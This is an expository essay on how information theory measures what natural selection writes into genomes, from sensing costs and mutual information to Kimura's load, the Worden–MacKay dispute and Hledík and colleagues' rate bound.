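Close to maximum growth, the extra information a cell needs to grow faster depends mainly on how many genes it has to control. Halving the remaining shortfall in growth raises the minimum information required by half a bit per gene, or 5 bits for ten genes.

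Noise in cells limits the information a single gene's activity can carry, by earlier estimates to less than three bits and usually less than two. Taylor and colleagues conjecture that cells need nearly as much information as their genes can carry. They present this as a conjecture because it rests on little data, essentially one set of genes and an assumed distribution of lactose concentrations.

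They also conclude, contrary to a common intuition, that evolution selects for bits, though this is true only in a limited sense. A cell needs a minimum amount of information to reach a given growth rate, but it may carry far more without growing any faster. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) makes the more careful claim that collecting bits cannot be an organism's goal, although any real goal requires a minimum number of them.

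Moffett and Eckford (2021), in *Minimal informational requirements for fitness*, apply the same method to lineages whose members sense the environment separately. If two environments are equally likely and a mismatch is fatal, a lineage whose sensors are wrong 20 per cent of the time grows by 0.322 fewer doublings a year than one with perfect sensors. Those sensors need 0.278 bits of information about the environment. Reducing the loss to 0.1 doublings a year requires 0.65 bits.

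### What sensing costs

The values so far ignore the growth lost to running the sensor. Suppose that each bit of sensing reduces growth by half a doubling a year, and that the cue is shared and mismatch mild. A perfect cue then adds 0.415 doublings a year but takes away 0.5, so the lineage would do better without it. A cue that is right 80 per cent of the time adds 0.215 and takes away 0.139, a net gain of 0.076, and no other reliability does better. If each bit takes away a whole doubling or more, no shared cue can give a net gain, because a shared cue never adds more doublings than it carries bits. Moffett and Eckford prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is a single best level of sensing, below which an additional bit adds more growth than it takes away and above which it adds less.

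They apply the theory to *Enterococci*, bacteria that switch on resistance genes when they detect the antibiotic vancomycin. In their model, a cell's fitness is 2 with the genes off and 1.75 with them on when the antibiotic is absent, and 0.75 and 1 when it is present. A cell should therefore turn the genes on only if the signal raises the chance that the antibiotic is present above 3/11, about 27 per cent. Suppose the antibiotic is present a tenth of the time and the sensor is wrong 30 per cent of the time in both directions. A positive signal then raises the chance to only 21 per cent, so the best response is to leave the genes off whatever the signal. The sensor carries 0.04 bits but adds nothing to growth, so any resources spent on it are wasted. When the antibiotic is rare, the minimum information needed therefore jumps from zero to a substantial amount as the required growth rate rises.

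Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, draw a similar conclusion for individual animals, using expected reproductive success instead of a lineage's growth rate. Free information can never have a negative expected value, since an animal can ignore it. If acquiring information reduces expected reproductive success by c and does not change the best action, the information has a value of −c. They suggest this could help explain why sleeping animals respond so little to their surroundings, since staying alert when conditions are predictable reduces reproductive success without changing the best action. The argument shows that such a state can evolve without any other benefit, but not that sleep did evolve this way, and it does not determine the size of c.

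Direct evidence of sensing costs is harder to get. *Subpopulations of sensorless bacteria drive fitness in fluctuating environments* reports that some *E. coli* cells lack the proteins for detecting lactose, and that all the wild strains tested adapt to it with substantial delays. It infers that even a very low level of sensing must have a cost, or selection would have removed such cells. The energy needed to make so few molecules seems unlikely to explain the cost. A cell may instead be unable to make all its sensors at once, so having one means going without another. The inference that sensing has a cost is indirect and does not give the size of that cost.

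### Equal bits, unequal worth

Even when using a shared cue does not itself reduce growth, the number of bits it carries limits how much it can add to growth but does not determine the amount. A cue that reveals the coming weather with certainty in 27.8 per cent of years and gives no signal in the others carries 0.278 bits, the same as the cue that is right in 80 per cent of years. If a mismatch is fatal, the two cues add the same amount to growth. If a mismatched plant leaves 1 offspring, the certain cue adds 0.415 doublings in the years when it appears, an average of 0.115 a year. The cue that is right in 80 per cent of years adds an average of 0.215 a year, nearly twice as much.

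## What the information is information about

A cue that is right in 80 per cent of years carries 0.278 bits about the weather, whereas the information gain of 0.25 bits in the four-type example depends only on frequencies. Biologists still often describe figures like the second as information about the environment, as Frank does with the Jeffreys divergence J. Whether that description is accurate depends on which quantity one calculates.

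### Bits moved, bits left and bits shared

The information gain, D(q'||q), measures how far selection has moved the frequencies. A different relative entropy, D(target||q), measures how far they still are from some target distribution. Harper's potential information is one example, and Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, interpret this kind of quantity as the information that a population has left to learn. The mutual information between environment and type measures how much an observer could learn about the environment by examining an organism. Only the mutual information treats the environment as a random variable.

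If the target is a population made up entirely of type i, the remaining distance is log2(1/q_i). For type 1 it falls from 2 bits to 1 in the first round. For type 2 it stays at 2 bits, because type 2 keeps its share of a quarter. In general, one round of selection changes the remaining distance to a target distribution m by

log2(mean w) − sum of m_i log2(w_i)

so the population gets closer only if the target's average log fitness exceeds the logarithm of mean fitness. Type 2 has a fitness of 2, which equals the mean in the first round. Mean fitness then rises to 2.75, and from the second round on the population moves away from type 2.

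Calculating mutual information requires a list of environments the population might have lived in. Suppose there are four, all equally likely. Each favours a different type, giving it a fitness of 4, the next type 2 and the other two 1. An observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the environment. After one round, the types are equally common when pooled over the four environments, with an entropy of 2 bits, while the entropy within each environment is 1.75 bits. A randomly drawn member of the population therefore provides 0.25 of the 2 bits needed to identify the environment. The table follows a population in the environment that favours type 1.

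| Rounds | Information gain in that round | Remaining distance to all type 1 | Remaining distance to all type 2 | Mutual information between environment and one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 2.46 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 3.21 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 4.10 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 5.05 | 1.78 |

After ten rounds, a single member carries 1.99 bits of information about the environment. A census of the whole population would identify the environment after one round, because each environment produces a different list of frequencies.

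The mutual information here equals the information gain measured from the start, as with the 0.81 bits after two rounds, only because the four environments are equally likely and mirror one another. If only the environments favouring types 1 and 2 were possible, a member drawn after one round would carry 0.13 bits of information about the environment. If only one environment were possible, the population would move exactly as far, but its members would carry no information about the environment, because the environment would already be known.

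### Drift, reversal and cycles

Suppose a population of 400 has four equally common types with the same fitness. Chance alone leaves a single type after about 700 generations on average. The information gain since the start is then 2 bits, as much as selection could produce with four types. The mutual information between the surviving type and the environment is zero, because which type survives doesn't depend on the environment.

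An observer who looks at too few populations could still mistake the effects of drift for information about the environment. Suppose there are four islands, one for each kind of environment, and drift has left a single type on each. If the observer treats these four results as the true relation between environment and type, the apparent mutual information is 1.3 bits on average, and the full 2 bits in 9 per cent of cases. The error disappears with many islands of each kind. Peck and Waxman note that drift can in theory create any correlation between organisms and environments, but they consider it an implausible explanation for the large amounts of information in real organisms.

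Suppose the environment reverses after one round, so that the fitnesses of 4, 2, 1 and 1 become 1, 2, 4 and 4. The frequencies go from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 back to 1/4 each. Each round has an information gain of 0.25 bits and a J of 0.5 bits, so J totals 1 bit over the two rounds, although the population ends where it started. The remaining distance to type 1 goes from 2 bits to 1 and back to 2. If each of the four environments reverses in this way, the final frequencies are the same in all of them, and the mutual information returns to zero. Similarly, in any population at equilibrium, such as the one in Frank's sex-ratio example, selection adds bits in every generation and other forces such as mutation undo the gain.

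Cycles are also a problem for remaining distance. Suppose three types play rock-paper-scissors, and each type's growth rate is the share of the population it beats minus the share that beats it. A population of half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors becomes half paper, then half scissors, then half rock again. Each stage is 0.25 bits from the one before, so an observer who measures the population at each stage records 0.75 bits every cycle. The natural target is the even mixture. By Akin's theorem, the remaining distance falls only while the target mixture would have a higher average growth rate than the current population. Here the two rates are always equal, so the remaining distance stays at 0.08 bits and the population gains no information about the target.

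Here the mutual information depends on what the observer knows. In the opposite game, where rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beat rock, the population follows the same cycle backwards. A single snapshot at a random time is equally likely in both games, so it carries no information about which one the types are playing. Two snapshots in quick succession would reveal the direction of the cycle.

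### Information about the objective

The environment matters in these examples because it determines which types do well. More generally, an objective is the criterion by which types are selected or a model is scored. The information about the objective can be defined as the mutual information I(O;S), where O is the objective, drawn from a set of objectives that might have applied, and S is the resulting system, such as an organism or a trained model. Its value depends on which objectives are in the set and how probable each one is, as the change from 0.25 to 0.13 bits showed.

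A system can't contain more information about the objective than it received. Let F be the feedback, meaning everything that reached the system and depended on the objective. For a population, the feedback consists of which individuals reproduced and how much. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which splits the information that F and S together carry about O in two ways:

I(O; F,S) = I(O;F) + I(O;S|F) = I(O;S) + I(O;F|S)

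I(O;S|F) is the information that S adds for someone who already knows F. It is zero, because the objective affects the system only through the feedback. I(O;F|S) is an average of relative entropies, so it can't be negative. Hence

I(O;S) ≤ I(O;F)

If the feedback is a string of k binary digits, it carries at most k bits, so by the data-processing inequality the system also carries at most k bits.

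Suppose a plant breeder has equal amounts of four varieties, and a customer wants one of them but says only that it is one of the first two. The breeder tosses a coin to choose between those two and discards the other three varieties. The information gain is 2 bits, but the crop carries only 1 bit about what the customer wanted, because the other bit came from the coin. If the breeder also knew something about the customer's tastes, that knowledge would have to count as feedback too.

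*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the inequality to the design of AI systems. A designer with a true reward function sends an agent a message about it, such as a set of choices between outcomes, and the agent builds a substitute reward function from the message. A fixed-length message must have at least as many bits as the mutual information between the substitute and the true reward function. If the length can vary, the length itself can convey information, so the average message may be slightly shorter, by at most about 11 bits when the mutual information is 1,000 bits.

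### Counting the information in a genome

Biologists rarely know what the alternatives to an organism's environment were, so Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, measure the information in a genome as the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy that remains in an adapted population. A site in DNA can hold any of four bases, so it stores 2 bits if every member of the population has the same base there and none if all four are equally common. The amount of information depends on where the organism lives. By their account, the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* has a complexity of nearly a million base pairs in the nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive there. According to *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, the information content of a genome without reference to an environment is "a meaningless concept".

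Adami and colleagues tested the measure in Avida, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each program had 100 instructions, chosen from 28 possible ones, so each instruction could hold up to 4.8 bits. Between two genomes 203 generations apart, complexity rose from about 49 instructions to 55 as a new gene appeared, a gain of about 27 bits.

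The measure is meant to describe a relation to the environment, but its formula calculates the information gained starting from a population in which all sequences are equally common. It equals mutual information with the environment only if the sequences would be equally common when pooled over all possible environments. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, starts with the same formula. With N types, the formula gives log2(N) bits when only one type remains, so a population must lose about N variants to gain log2(N) bits. In the four-type example, the population loses three types to gain 2 bits.

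The formula therefore fails the drift test when applied directly to the frequencies in a population, since a single type left by chance scores the full 2 bits. Adami and colleagues found a milder version of this error in Avida. When a successful program took over the population, its useless instructions spread with it and looked as if selection had preserved them. The estimated complexity was too high at first, then fell as mutations scrambled those instructions. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, avoid this by making every possible single change to a genome and measuring the fitness of each mutant. A site where changes do no harm counts as storing no information. Four equally fit types would then score zero, however few of them had survived. Tracking 400 programs for 14,000 generations with this method took more than 10 billion fitness measurements.

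Adami and colleagues exclude the other two cases, reversals and rock-paper-scissors, by limiting their claim. They argue that complexity must increase only when the environment is fixed and the population is large and asexual, with each member's fitness depending on its own sequence alone. Mirmomeni and colleagues expect an abrupt change of environment to almost always lower the information in a genome, because sequences that predicted the old conditions may be useless in the new ones.

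Peck and Waxman show that testing mutants can still give the wrong answer when sites interact. They use the most extreme form of the NK model, a standard model of such interactions, in which changing one site alters the effect of changes at every other site. A population starts with a random genome and evolves until every single change would be harmful. With 5 million sites, this takes only about 17 beneficial mutations. Every site now passes the test, so the count is 10 million bits, but selection has changed only about one site in 300,000. The rest of the genome is random, and an observer could use it mainly to infer roughly where the population started.

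Peck and Waxman also object to mutual information because it ignores whether organisms suit their environment. If the least fit type in each of the four environments had become the most common instead, a randomly drawn member would still carry 0.25 bits. They propose a measure that is approximately log2(number of possible types ÷ number of types at least as fit as this one). The approximation can be off by up to 4 bits, so it is meant for whole genomes, but four types are enough to illustrate the formula. Type 1 scores 2, type 2 scores 1, and types 3 and 4 score 0. Selection raises the population's average from 0.75 to 1.25. If types 3 and 4 had shares of 1/4 and 1/2, with 1/8 for each of the others, the average would be only 0.375. Under drift, the average over many populations stays at 0.75. When the environment reverses, the score drops from 1.25 to 0.35, and the next round of selection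 raises it to 0.60. The drawback is that one has to know every type's fitness.

### Information in the selector and in the agent

For a changing environment, Krakauer switches to the mutual information between genomes and environments. He describes selection as a version of Maxwell's demon, the imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. In his version, the environment is the demon and sorts genomes, and drift is the demon's "indifference". His main principle is that organisms cannot be more complex than their selective environment, and that learned behaviour cannot be more complex than the reward signal.

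For mutual information, this follows from the data-processing inequality, and it passes the drift and reversal tests. It doesn't follow for complexity in other senses. The breeder's crop was more specific than the customer's message, and a genome in the NK model can be millions of sites long after selection has made 17 choices. Krakauer suggests that organisms can escape the limit by changing their own environment, though he calls this speculative. A bird's nest may favour new traits in birds, which may lead to more elaborate nests. Such a loop could make both birds and nests more complicated, but it couldn't give the birds more information about the climate than they had gained through its effects on their survival.

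Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring how many bits an agent's internal state holds about its environment, and dividing the bits it acquires by the energy it uses. Let Z describe which environment the agent is in, and let W be the agent's state, such as its weights or memory. The information held is I(W;Z). The information acquired in an episode is I(W after; Z | W before), the bits about Z that the new state adds for someone who knows the old one. By the data-processing inequality, this gain cannot exceed what the agent's experience reveals about Z. The test includes a choice of Z, and Takahashi and Hayashi recommend leaving out details that don't affect what the agent can observe, so that nobody can inflate the score by adding them.

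Random changes to the state add nothing to either figure, so both pass the drift test. Only the information held passes the reversal test. Suppose the state is the frequencies of the four types. In the first round the population acquires 2 bits, because its frequencies identify the environment. The reversal returns all frequencies to 1/4, so the population holds 0 bits. Acquired information can't be negative, so it is 0 for that round and the total acquired stays at 2. The two figures can differ even within a single episode. For example, an agent's memory might be a light switch that starts in a random position and that the agent flips if it rains. Someone who knows the old position can work out the weather from the new one, so the agent has acquired 1 bit, but the switch on its own carries none. In the rock-paper-scissors case, an agent needs a memory of at least two moments to hold any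 information about the direction of the cycle.

Takahashi and Hayashi's measure involves no reward, and they note that a high score doesn't guarantee success at any goal. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, instead ask how much information about the environment an agent needs, at minimum, to reach a given average reward. Suppose one of four actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Guessing needs no information and earns 0.25 on average. An average of 0.5 needs at least 0.21 bits, and an average of 1 needs 2 bits. No average reward in this setting can require more than 2 bits, because 2 bits are enough to identify any of the four actions. But an agent can learn far more than that. If an action's reward is instead a number with endless decimals that the agent sees exactly, a single try gives infinite information, almost all of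 it useless for choosing an action.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove exactly how much information an optimal agent's policy carries about its environment. The environment has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. At the start, all possible sets of probabilities are equally likely. The agent's policy fixes one action for each state, so there are m^n policies. For any two policies, swapping the effects of the actions on which they differ turns every environment where one is best into an environment where the other is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and ties are negligibly rare. Learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of m^n, so it provides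 n log2(m) bits of information. With three states and two actions there are eight policies, and learning the best one provides 3 bits about the environment.

A policy chosen at random carries no information about the environment, so the result passes the drift test. The theorem doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors, because it assumes that the probabilities stay fixed whatever the agent does. Reversing the reward, so that the best states become the worst, changes which policy is best but leaves the information at n log2(m) bits, because the theorem holds for every reward that isn't the same in all states. The theorem also implies that each policy is equally likely to be the best one whatever the reward is. An observer who sees the best policy but doesn't know how the environment works therefore learns 3 bits about the environment if they know the reward, but learns nothing about the reward if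 they don't know it.

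## How much information selection can write into a genome and keep

A genome can't hold more information about its environment than selection has supplied, and mutation steadily erases some of it. Since the 1960s, biologists have tried to calculate how many bits selection can add per generation and how many it can protect from mutation. Estimates of the rate at which selection adds information range from a fraction of a bit to many thousands of bits per generation. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how to define information, what a population must give up to gain it, and whether genes affect fitness independently of one another.

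### The load of a substitution

Kimura considered a beneficial type that starts rare and replaces all the others. If its starting frequency is q_1, the replacement adds log2(1/q_1) bits of information by Kimura's definition. Until it is complete, the population grows more slowly than it would if every member had the best type. The substitution load is this lost growth, added up over the generations. The update rule gives the loss in one generation as

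log2(w_1) − log2(mean w) = log2(q'_1/q_1)

which is the logarithm of the factor by which the best type's share grows. In the sum over generations all the intermediate frequencies cancel, so the total load is log2(1/q_1), the same as the information. In the four-type example, a population made up only of type 1 would double twice per generation. The mixed population falls short of that by 1 doubling in the first round, then by 0.54, 0.25, 0.11 and so on, and the shortfalls add up to 2. Weaker selection spreads the same total over more generations.

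This limits how fast selection can add information if a species can tolerate only so much load per generation. Kimura estimated that limit at 0.199 in natural units, or 0.29 bits, by hypothesizing that evolution minimizes the total genetic load. At that rate, the ancestors of today's higher animals would have accumulated on the order of 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

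In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating adaptive information*, McGee (2021) tested whether load equals information gain, using four strains of *E. coli* that differed in one gene and grew at different rates. The fastest strain carried a green fluorescent marker and the others a red one. McGee grew mixtures of them for 36 hours, diluting the cultures so that they never ran out of food, and counted the cells every four hours. Contrary to Kimura's version of the theory, the load did not always exceed the information gain, and the two did not end up equal. This was because growth rates fluctuated from one interval to the next, even in a carefully controlled culture, while Kimura had assumed that the best type's fitness stays constant. When McGee compared the population in each interval with the fastest strain's growth in that interval, the load stayed above the information gain in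 all nine competitions, and the two converged as the fastest strain took over.

That agreement nearly follows from arithmetic, because the growth of the fastest strain and that of the whole culture differ by exactly the change in the strain's share, whatever causes the change. So the experiment is better evidence that Kimura's fixed standard fails in practice than that the corrected law holds.

Many biologists objected to calling the load a cost, since a population that evolves is better off than one that doesn't. The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein, whom McGee quotes, answered that selection is costly because it is "less efficient than divine intervention". McGee prefers a measure from learning theory called regret, which compares the population with a rival that it could actually have contained. One version is the growth of the best single type over the whole period minus the growth of the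 population. In the earlier case where the environment of the four types reverses after one round, a population that always had the best type would have grown 16-fold, while the real one grew fourfold, so the load is 2 bits. But the frequencies return to their starting values, so the population gains no lasting information. The regret is zero, because each of the four types on its own would also have grown fourfold.

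In any environment, the total regret against the best type is at least the information gain since the start and at most log2(1/q_1), where q_1 is that type's starting frequency. The lower limit holds because, by Karev's identity, the information gain equals the average regret measured against the types of the present members, and an average can't exceed its largest term. The upper limit follows from the same argument that showed the betting market's score stays close to the best bettor's. Total regret therefore stays bounded over any number of generations, and the average regret per generation shrinks towards zero. Learning theorists call a method with this property a no-regret method, and McGee applies the term to selection.

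### One bit per generation, or thousands

In Kimura's analysis, types are copied whole. Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, and the limit is then less clear. Robert Worden argued in 1995 that sex makes no difference to the limit, and *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends this claim against a rival calculation.

Worden counts only information that shows in the organism's form or behaviour, which he calls genetic information in the phenotype. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue eyes, the species gains one bit. It also gains one bit if the standard deviation of its members' weights shrinks from 10 kilograms to 5. The long-term gain is less than about log2(N/2) bits per generation for a species in which each pair has N offspring on average. This resembles the cap on one round's information gain, the logarithm of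 the largest relative fitness, because in a population of constant size a pair leaves two surviving offspring on average, so no pair can do better than N/2 times the average. Four offspring per pair give a limit of 1 bit, and sixteen give 3. This total is shared among all the species' traits, so the brain or the immune system gets only a fraction of a bit. Worden concedes that his proof of the limit isn't rigorous.

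The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model a genome is a string of G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to roughly one bit per generation. If offspring mix their parents' genomes, it gains on the order of √G good sites per generation.

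If a genome has 10,000 sites, each good with probability 1/2, individuals have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the next generation averages about 5,040 good sites. Mixing the survivors' genomes restores the spread, and the following generation gains nearly 40 more. Without mixing, a lineage can combine two good mutations only if the second arises in a descendant of the individual that carried the first, and good mutations in separate lineages compete.

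The forty good sites gained in the first generation, however, amount to only 0.46 bits. Each site is now good with probability 0.504 instead of 0.5, and 0.46 bits is the relative entropy of the new genomes from random ones. This figure grows with the square of the shift in probability. After ten generations each site is good with probability 0.54 and the relative entropy is about 46 bits, whereas discarding half of a clonal population ten times would give 10 bits. If selection continues at this pace, nearly every site is good after about 200 generations, for a total of 10,000 bits, or about 50 per generation. MacKay's model therefore does exceed the limit of one bit per generation, but not in the first generation.

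Worden objects that MacKay never defined the information, since only a privileged observer could tell good sites from bad ones. Relative entropy avoids this problem because it requires only the probabilities of genomes with and without selection. Worden's main objection is that fitness doesn't add up across genes. A protein works only if its whole sequence folds properly, a chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes, and an eye or a brain fails if one part of the design is wrong. So fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, which is zero if any term is zero.

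MacKay's result still holds if each good site multiplies fitness by the same factor, because the individuals with the most good sites are still the fittest and the same half survives. The objection applies when a change helps only in combination with others, as with most changes to a protein's core. In the extreme case, the NK model with maximal interaction, selection stops after very few changes.

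Worden's own example, a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent, depends on the same point. No individual will have all 40 bits by chance, so the organ evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right version, which takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to speed up the spread of a fitter variant.

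Sex doesn't speed up any single stage, but it allows independent stages to overlap. Suppose a species undergoes a hundred such changes at once, in unrelated traits. By Worden's accounting it gains 400 bits in 130 generations, or 3 bits per generation, which is three times the limit for a species with four offspring per pair. When all the better versions have reached half the population, the standard deviation of fitness among real individuals is only about 10 per cent. The load looks ruinous, at 1.4 doublings per generation, only when it is measured against an ideal individual with all hundred better versions, who would have 1.02^50 = 2.7 times the average fitness. No such individual exists, because the chance of having all hundred is one in 2^100. The dispute therefore depends on how many useful changes can spread independently, and a limit based on the ideal individual will be too strict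 whenever there are many.

### Information as distance from neutral evolution

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, replace these competing counts with one definition. Imagine many populations evolving under identical conditions. Mutation and chance make them differ, and selection makes some outcomes more common than they would be in neutral evolution, meaning evolution without differences in fitness. If ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) its probability without, the information is

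D(U) = sum over u of ψ(u) log2(ψ(u)/φ(u))

Selection writes no information into the genome when four equally fit types drift until one remains, because each outcome is as likely as it would be without selection. If selection fixes the bases at n sites in DNA and leaves the rest to chance, it writes 2n bits.

The outcome can be the state of the whole population, X, meaning the frequencies of all its genotypes. It can also be the genotype of one randomly chosen member, G, or that member's phenotype, Z. Each of these limits the next:

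D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z)

The proof uses the chain rule for relative entropy, which splits the joint information D(X,G) into either D(X) + D(G|X) or D(G) + D(X|G). Given the population's state, drawing a member at random works the same way with and without selection, so D(G|X) is zero. D(X|G) can't be negative, so D(X) is at least D(G). The same argument, with the organism's development in place of the random draw, shows that D(G) is at least D(Z).

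Suppose a gene has two versions, or alleles, A and a, and each population ends up with only one of them. Without selection, half the populations end up with A, and with selection, 90 per cent do. D(X) and D(G) are then both 0.53 bits. If 90 per cent of plants with A have red flowers and only 10 per cent of plants with a do, selection raises the share of red flowers from 50 per cent to 82 per cent, and D(Z) is 0.32 bits.

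Information about the whole population can be far larger than the information in one genome. Suppose a population of 400 starts with the four types at 1/4 each, and selection favours them as parents of the next 400 in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1 to 1. Each choice of parent contributes 0.25 bits, so after one round D(X), for the whole population, is 100 bits, while D(G), for one member's genotype, is only 0.25 bits. After many rounds, nearly every such population consists entirely of type 1, compared with a quarter of neutral populations, and D(X) and D(G) are both about 2 bits. Most of the 100 bits described the path the population took, and later generations erased them.

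### The bound on the rate

The same chain rule bounds the rate. Take the whole history of a population, from state X_0 to X_T. Its divergence from neutral histories is the sum of the divergence at the start and the extra divergence that each generation adds, given the generation before. Reading the history backwards, it is the divergence at the end plus a term for the path that led there. The path term can't be negative, so

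D(X_T) − D(X_0) ≤ sum over generations of D(X_t+1 | X_t)

Each term on the right is easy to calculate. In a population of N, the next generation results from N random choices of a parent. Without selection, a parent has genotype g with probability x_g, its current frequency. With selection, the probability is x_g times the relative fitness ŵ_g. One choice therefore contributes

C = sum over g of x_g ŵ_g log2(ŵ_g)

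bits, and N independent choices contribute N times as much. If organisms reproduce sexually and selection acts on both parents, there are two choices per offspring. Hence the information rises in one generation by at most N × C, or 2N × C with sexual reproduction, where C is averaged over the states that the population might be in.

Hledík and colleagues call C the cost of selection. It equals the information gain of a single round, so for weak selection it is about half the variance in relative fitness, divided by ln 2 to give bits. Worden's limit therefore caps C, at 1 bit for a species with four offspring per pair, but the information can rise at up to 2N times C.

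How much of this rate a genome achieves depends on how strong selection is. Suppose a single copy of a beneficial allele appears in a population of N = 100, and no other mutation interferes. In the end the allele either takes over completely, which geneticists call fixation, or disappears. Without selection it takes over with probability 1/100. If selection raises the probability to P, the information is

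P log2(100P) + (1 − P) log2(100(1 − P)/99)

With P = 0.05, this is 0.05 × 2.32 − 0.95 × 0.0595 = 0.06 bits. If fixation is certain, the second term is zero and the information is log2(100) = 6.64 bits.

When an allele at frequency x has a weak advantage s, selection raises its frequency by s x(1 − x) in one generation, which takes s² x(1 − x)/(2 ln 2) bits. That is s/(2 ln 2) bits per unit of rise. The allele's average total rise equals the increase in its probability of fixation, from 1/100 to P, so the total is s(P − 1/100)/(2 ln 2) bits.

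| Advantage of the allele | Probability of fixation | Information (bits) | Total cost of selection (bits) | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.00009 | 95 |
| 2.5% | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.00074 | 81 |
| Only carriers reproduce | 1 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 1 |

As the advantage shrinks, the last column approaches N, the most that the bound allows for asexual reproduction. In the bottom row the allele takes over in a single generation. The chance that a neutral allele would do so is one in 100^100, or 664 bits. Selection uses that much information to achieve this speed, but only the 6.64 bits of the final outcome remain. Weak selection lets the allele spread or vanish at nearly the neutral pace and shifts the odds slightly at every step. Selection could also collect 6.64 bits from about 111 alleles with an advantage of 2.5 per cent each.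 The population would end up with five or six of them, compared with about one by drift, and the selection needed would total 0.08 bits instead of 6.64.

Kimura and Worden derived their limits for populations without chance events, where a fitter type always wins. Hledík and colleagues attribute these stricter limits to that assumption, since such models cover only the bottom row of the table. McGee instead measures how far the allele frequencies move, which is 6.64 bits when an allele rises from one copy to fixation, whether through selection or luck. Hledík and colleagues would count 0.06 bits for an allele with a 5 per cent chance of fixation, averaged over the populations where it becomes fixed and those where it is lost.

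The bound allows very fast accumulation in a large population. With an effective population size of 10,000, sexual reproduction and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, it is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, this allows up to 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's maximum of 6 billion. Such a cost requires only a modest variance in relative fitness, about 0.04 by the formula for weak selection, though Hledík and colleagues give 0.018.

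They doubt that anything like this happened. Some of the selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and selection that changed direction would have undone earlier adaptation. The bound also applies to the state of the whole population, and a single genome may hold much less information. In 2010 the physicists Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig derived another ceiling from the rate of ongoing adaptation. It is stricter in the late stages, when a population has nearly stopped improving but selection must still remove harmful mutations.

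Even if selection never reaches the new bound, the bound weakens some conclusions that Worden drew from the old one. Worden allows the brain a tenth of a bit per generation, which over 100 million generations limits the design of any animal brain to about 10 million bits. The human brain expanded rapidly only in the last 2 million years, under 1 per cent of that time, so Worden concludes that humans share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates and that language reuses older machinery. At 20 years per generation, 2 million years are 100,000 generations, for which the new bound of 600 bits per generation gives 60 million bits, more than Worden's limit for the whole brain. Language may still depend mostly on older machinery, but the limit on information gain no longer implies that it must.

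### Keeping information against mutation

In 1937, J. B. S. Haldane calculated how much recurring harmful mutations lower a population's mean fitness. Suppose a harmful mutation arises in a fraction μ of offspring and lowers fitness by a fraction s. Its frequency settles at about μ/s, where selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them, and it lowers mean fitness by μ/s × s = μ. This loss doesn't depend on s because a milder mutation spreads to more individuals before selection eliminates it. With many sites, the total loss is proportional to their number, which suggests that selection can maintain only about 1/μ of them.

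Manfred Eigen found a similar limit in 1971 while studying the first replicating molecules. A genome of L sites with an error rate of μ per site copies itself perfectly with probability about e^(−Lμ). If selection discards half of the offspring each generation, it can keep the population error-free only while more than half of the copies are perfect, so L must be less than ln(2)/μ. An early replicator with an error rate of 1 per cent per site could have kept only about 69 sites intact.

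Yudkowsky (2007) applied this reasoning to mammals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Removing each mutation eventually requires one death or failure to reproduce. Mammals undergo roughly one bit of selection per generation and miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million. Selection could therefore protect at most 100 million bases, and at 2 bits per base the meaningful part of the human genome would fit into 25 megabytes.

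Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a small simulation in which each pair had four children and the fitter half survived. The results contradicted the argument. A faster version by the programmer Wei Dai showed that the amount of information the population could keep grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not the inverse. Yudkowsky withdrew the figure of 25 megabytes but kept the broader view that evolution adds about one bit per generation, because species don't visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

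The mistake is in how many mutations one death removes. Suppose individuals carry an average of 10,000 slightly harmful mutations, independently of one another, so that the standard deviation is 100. The fitter half of the population carries about 80 fewer than average. Discarding the other half each generation therefore offsets about 80 new mutations per individual, whereas Eigen's limit allows fewer than one. This requires sex, because sex keeps producing individuals with unusually many or few mutations.

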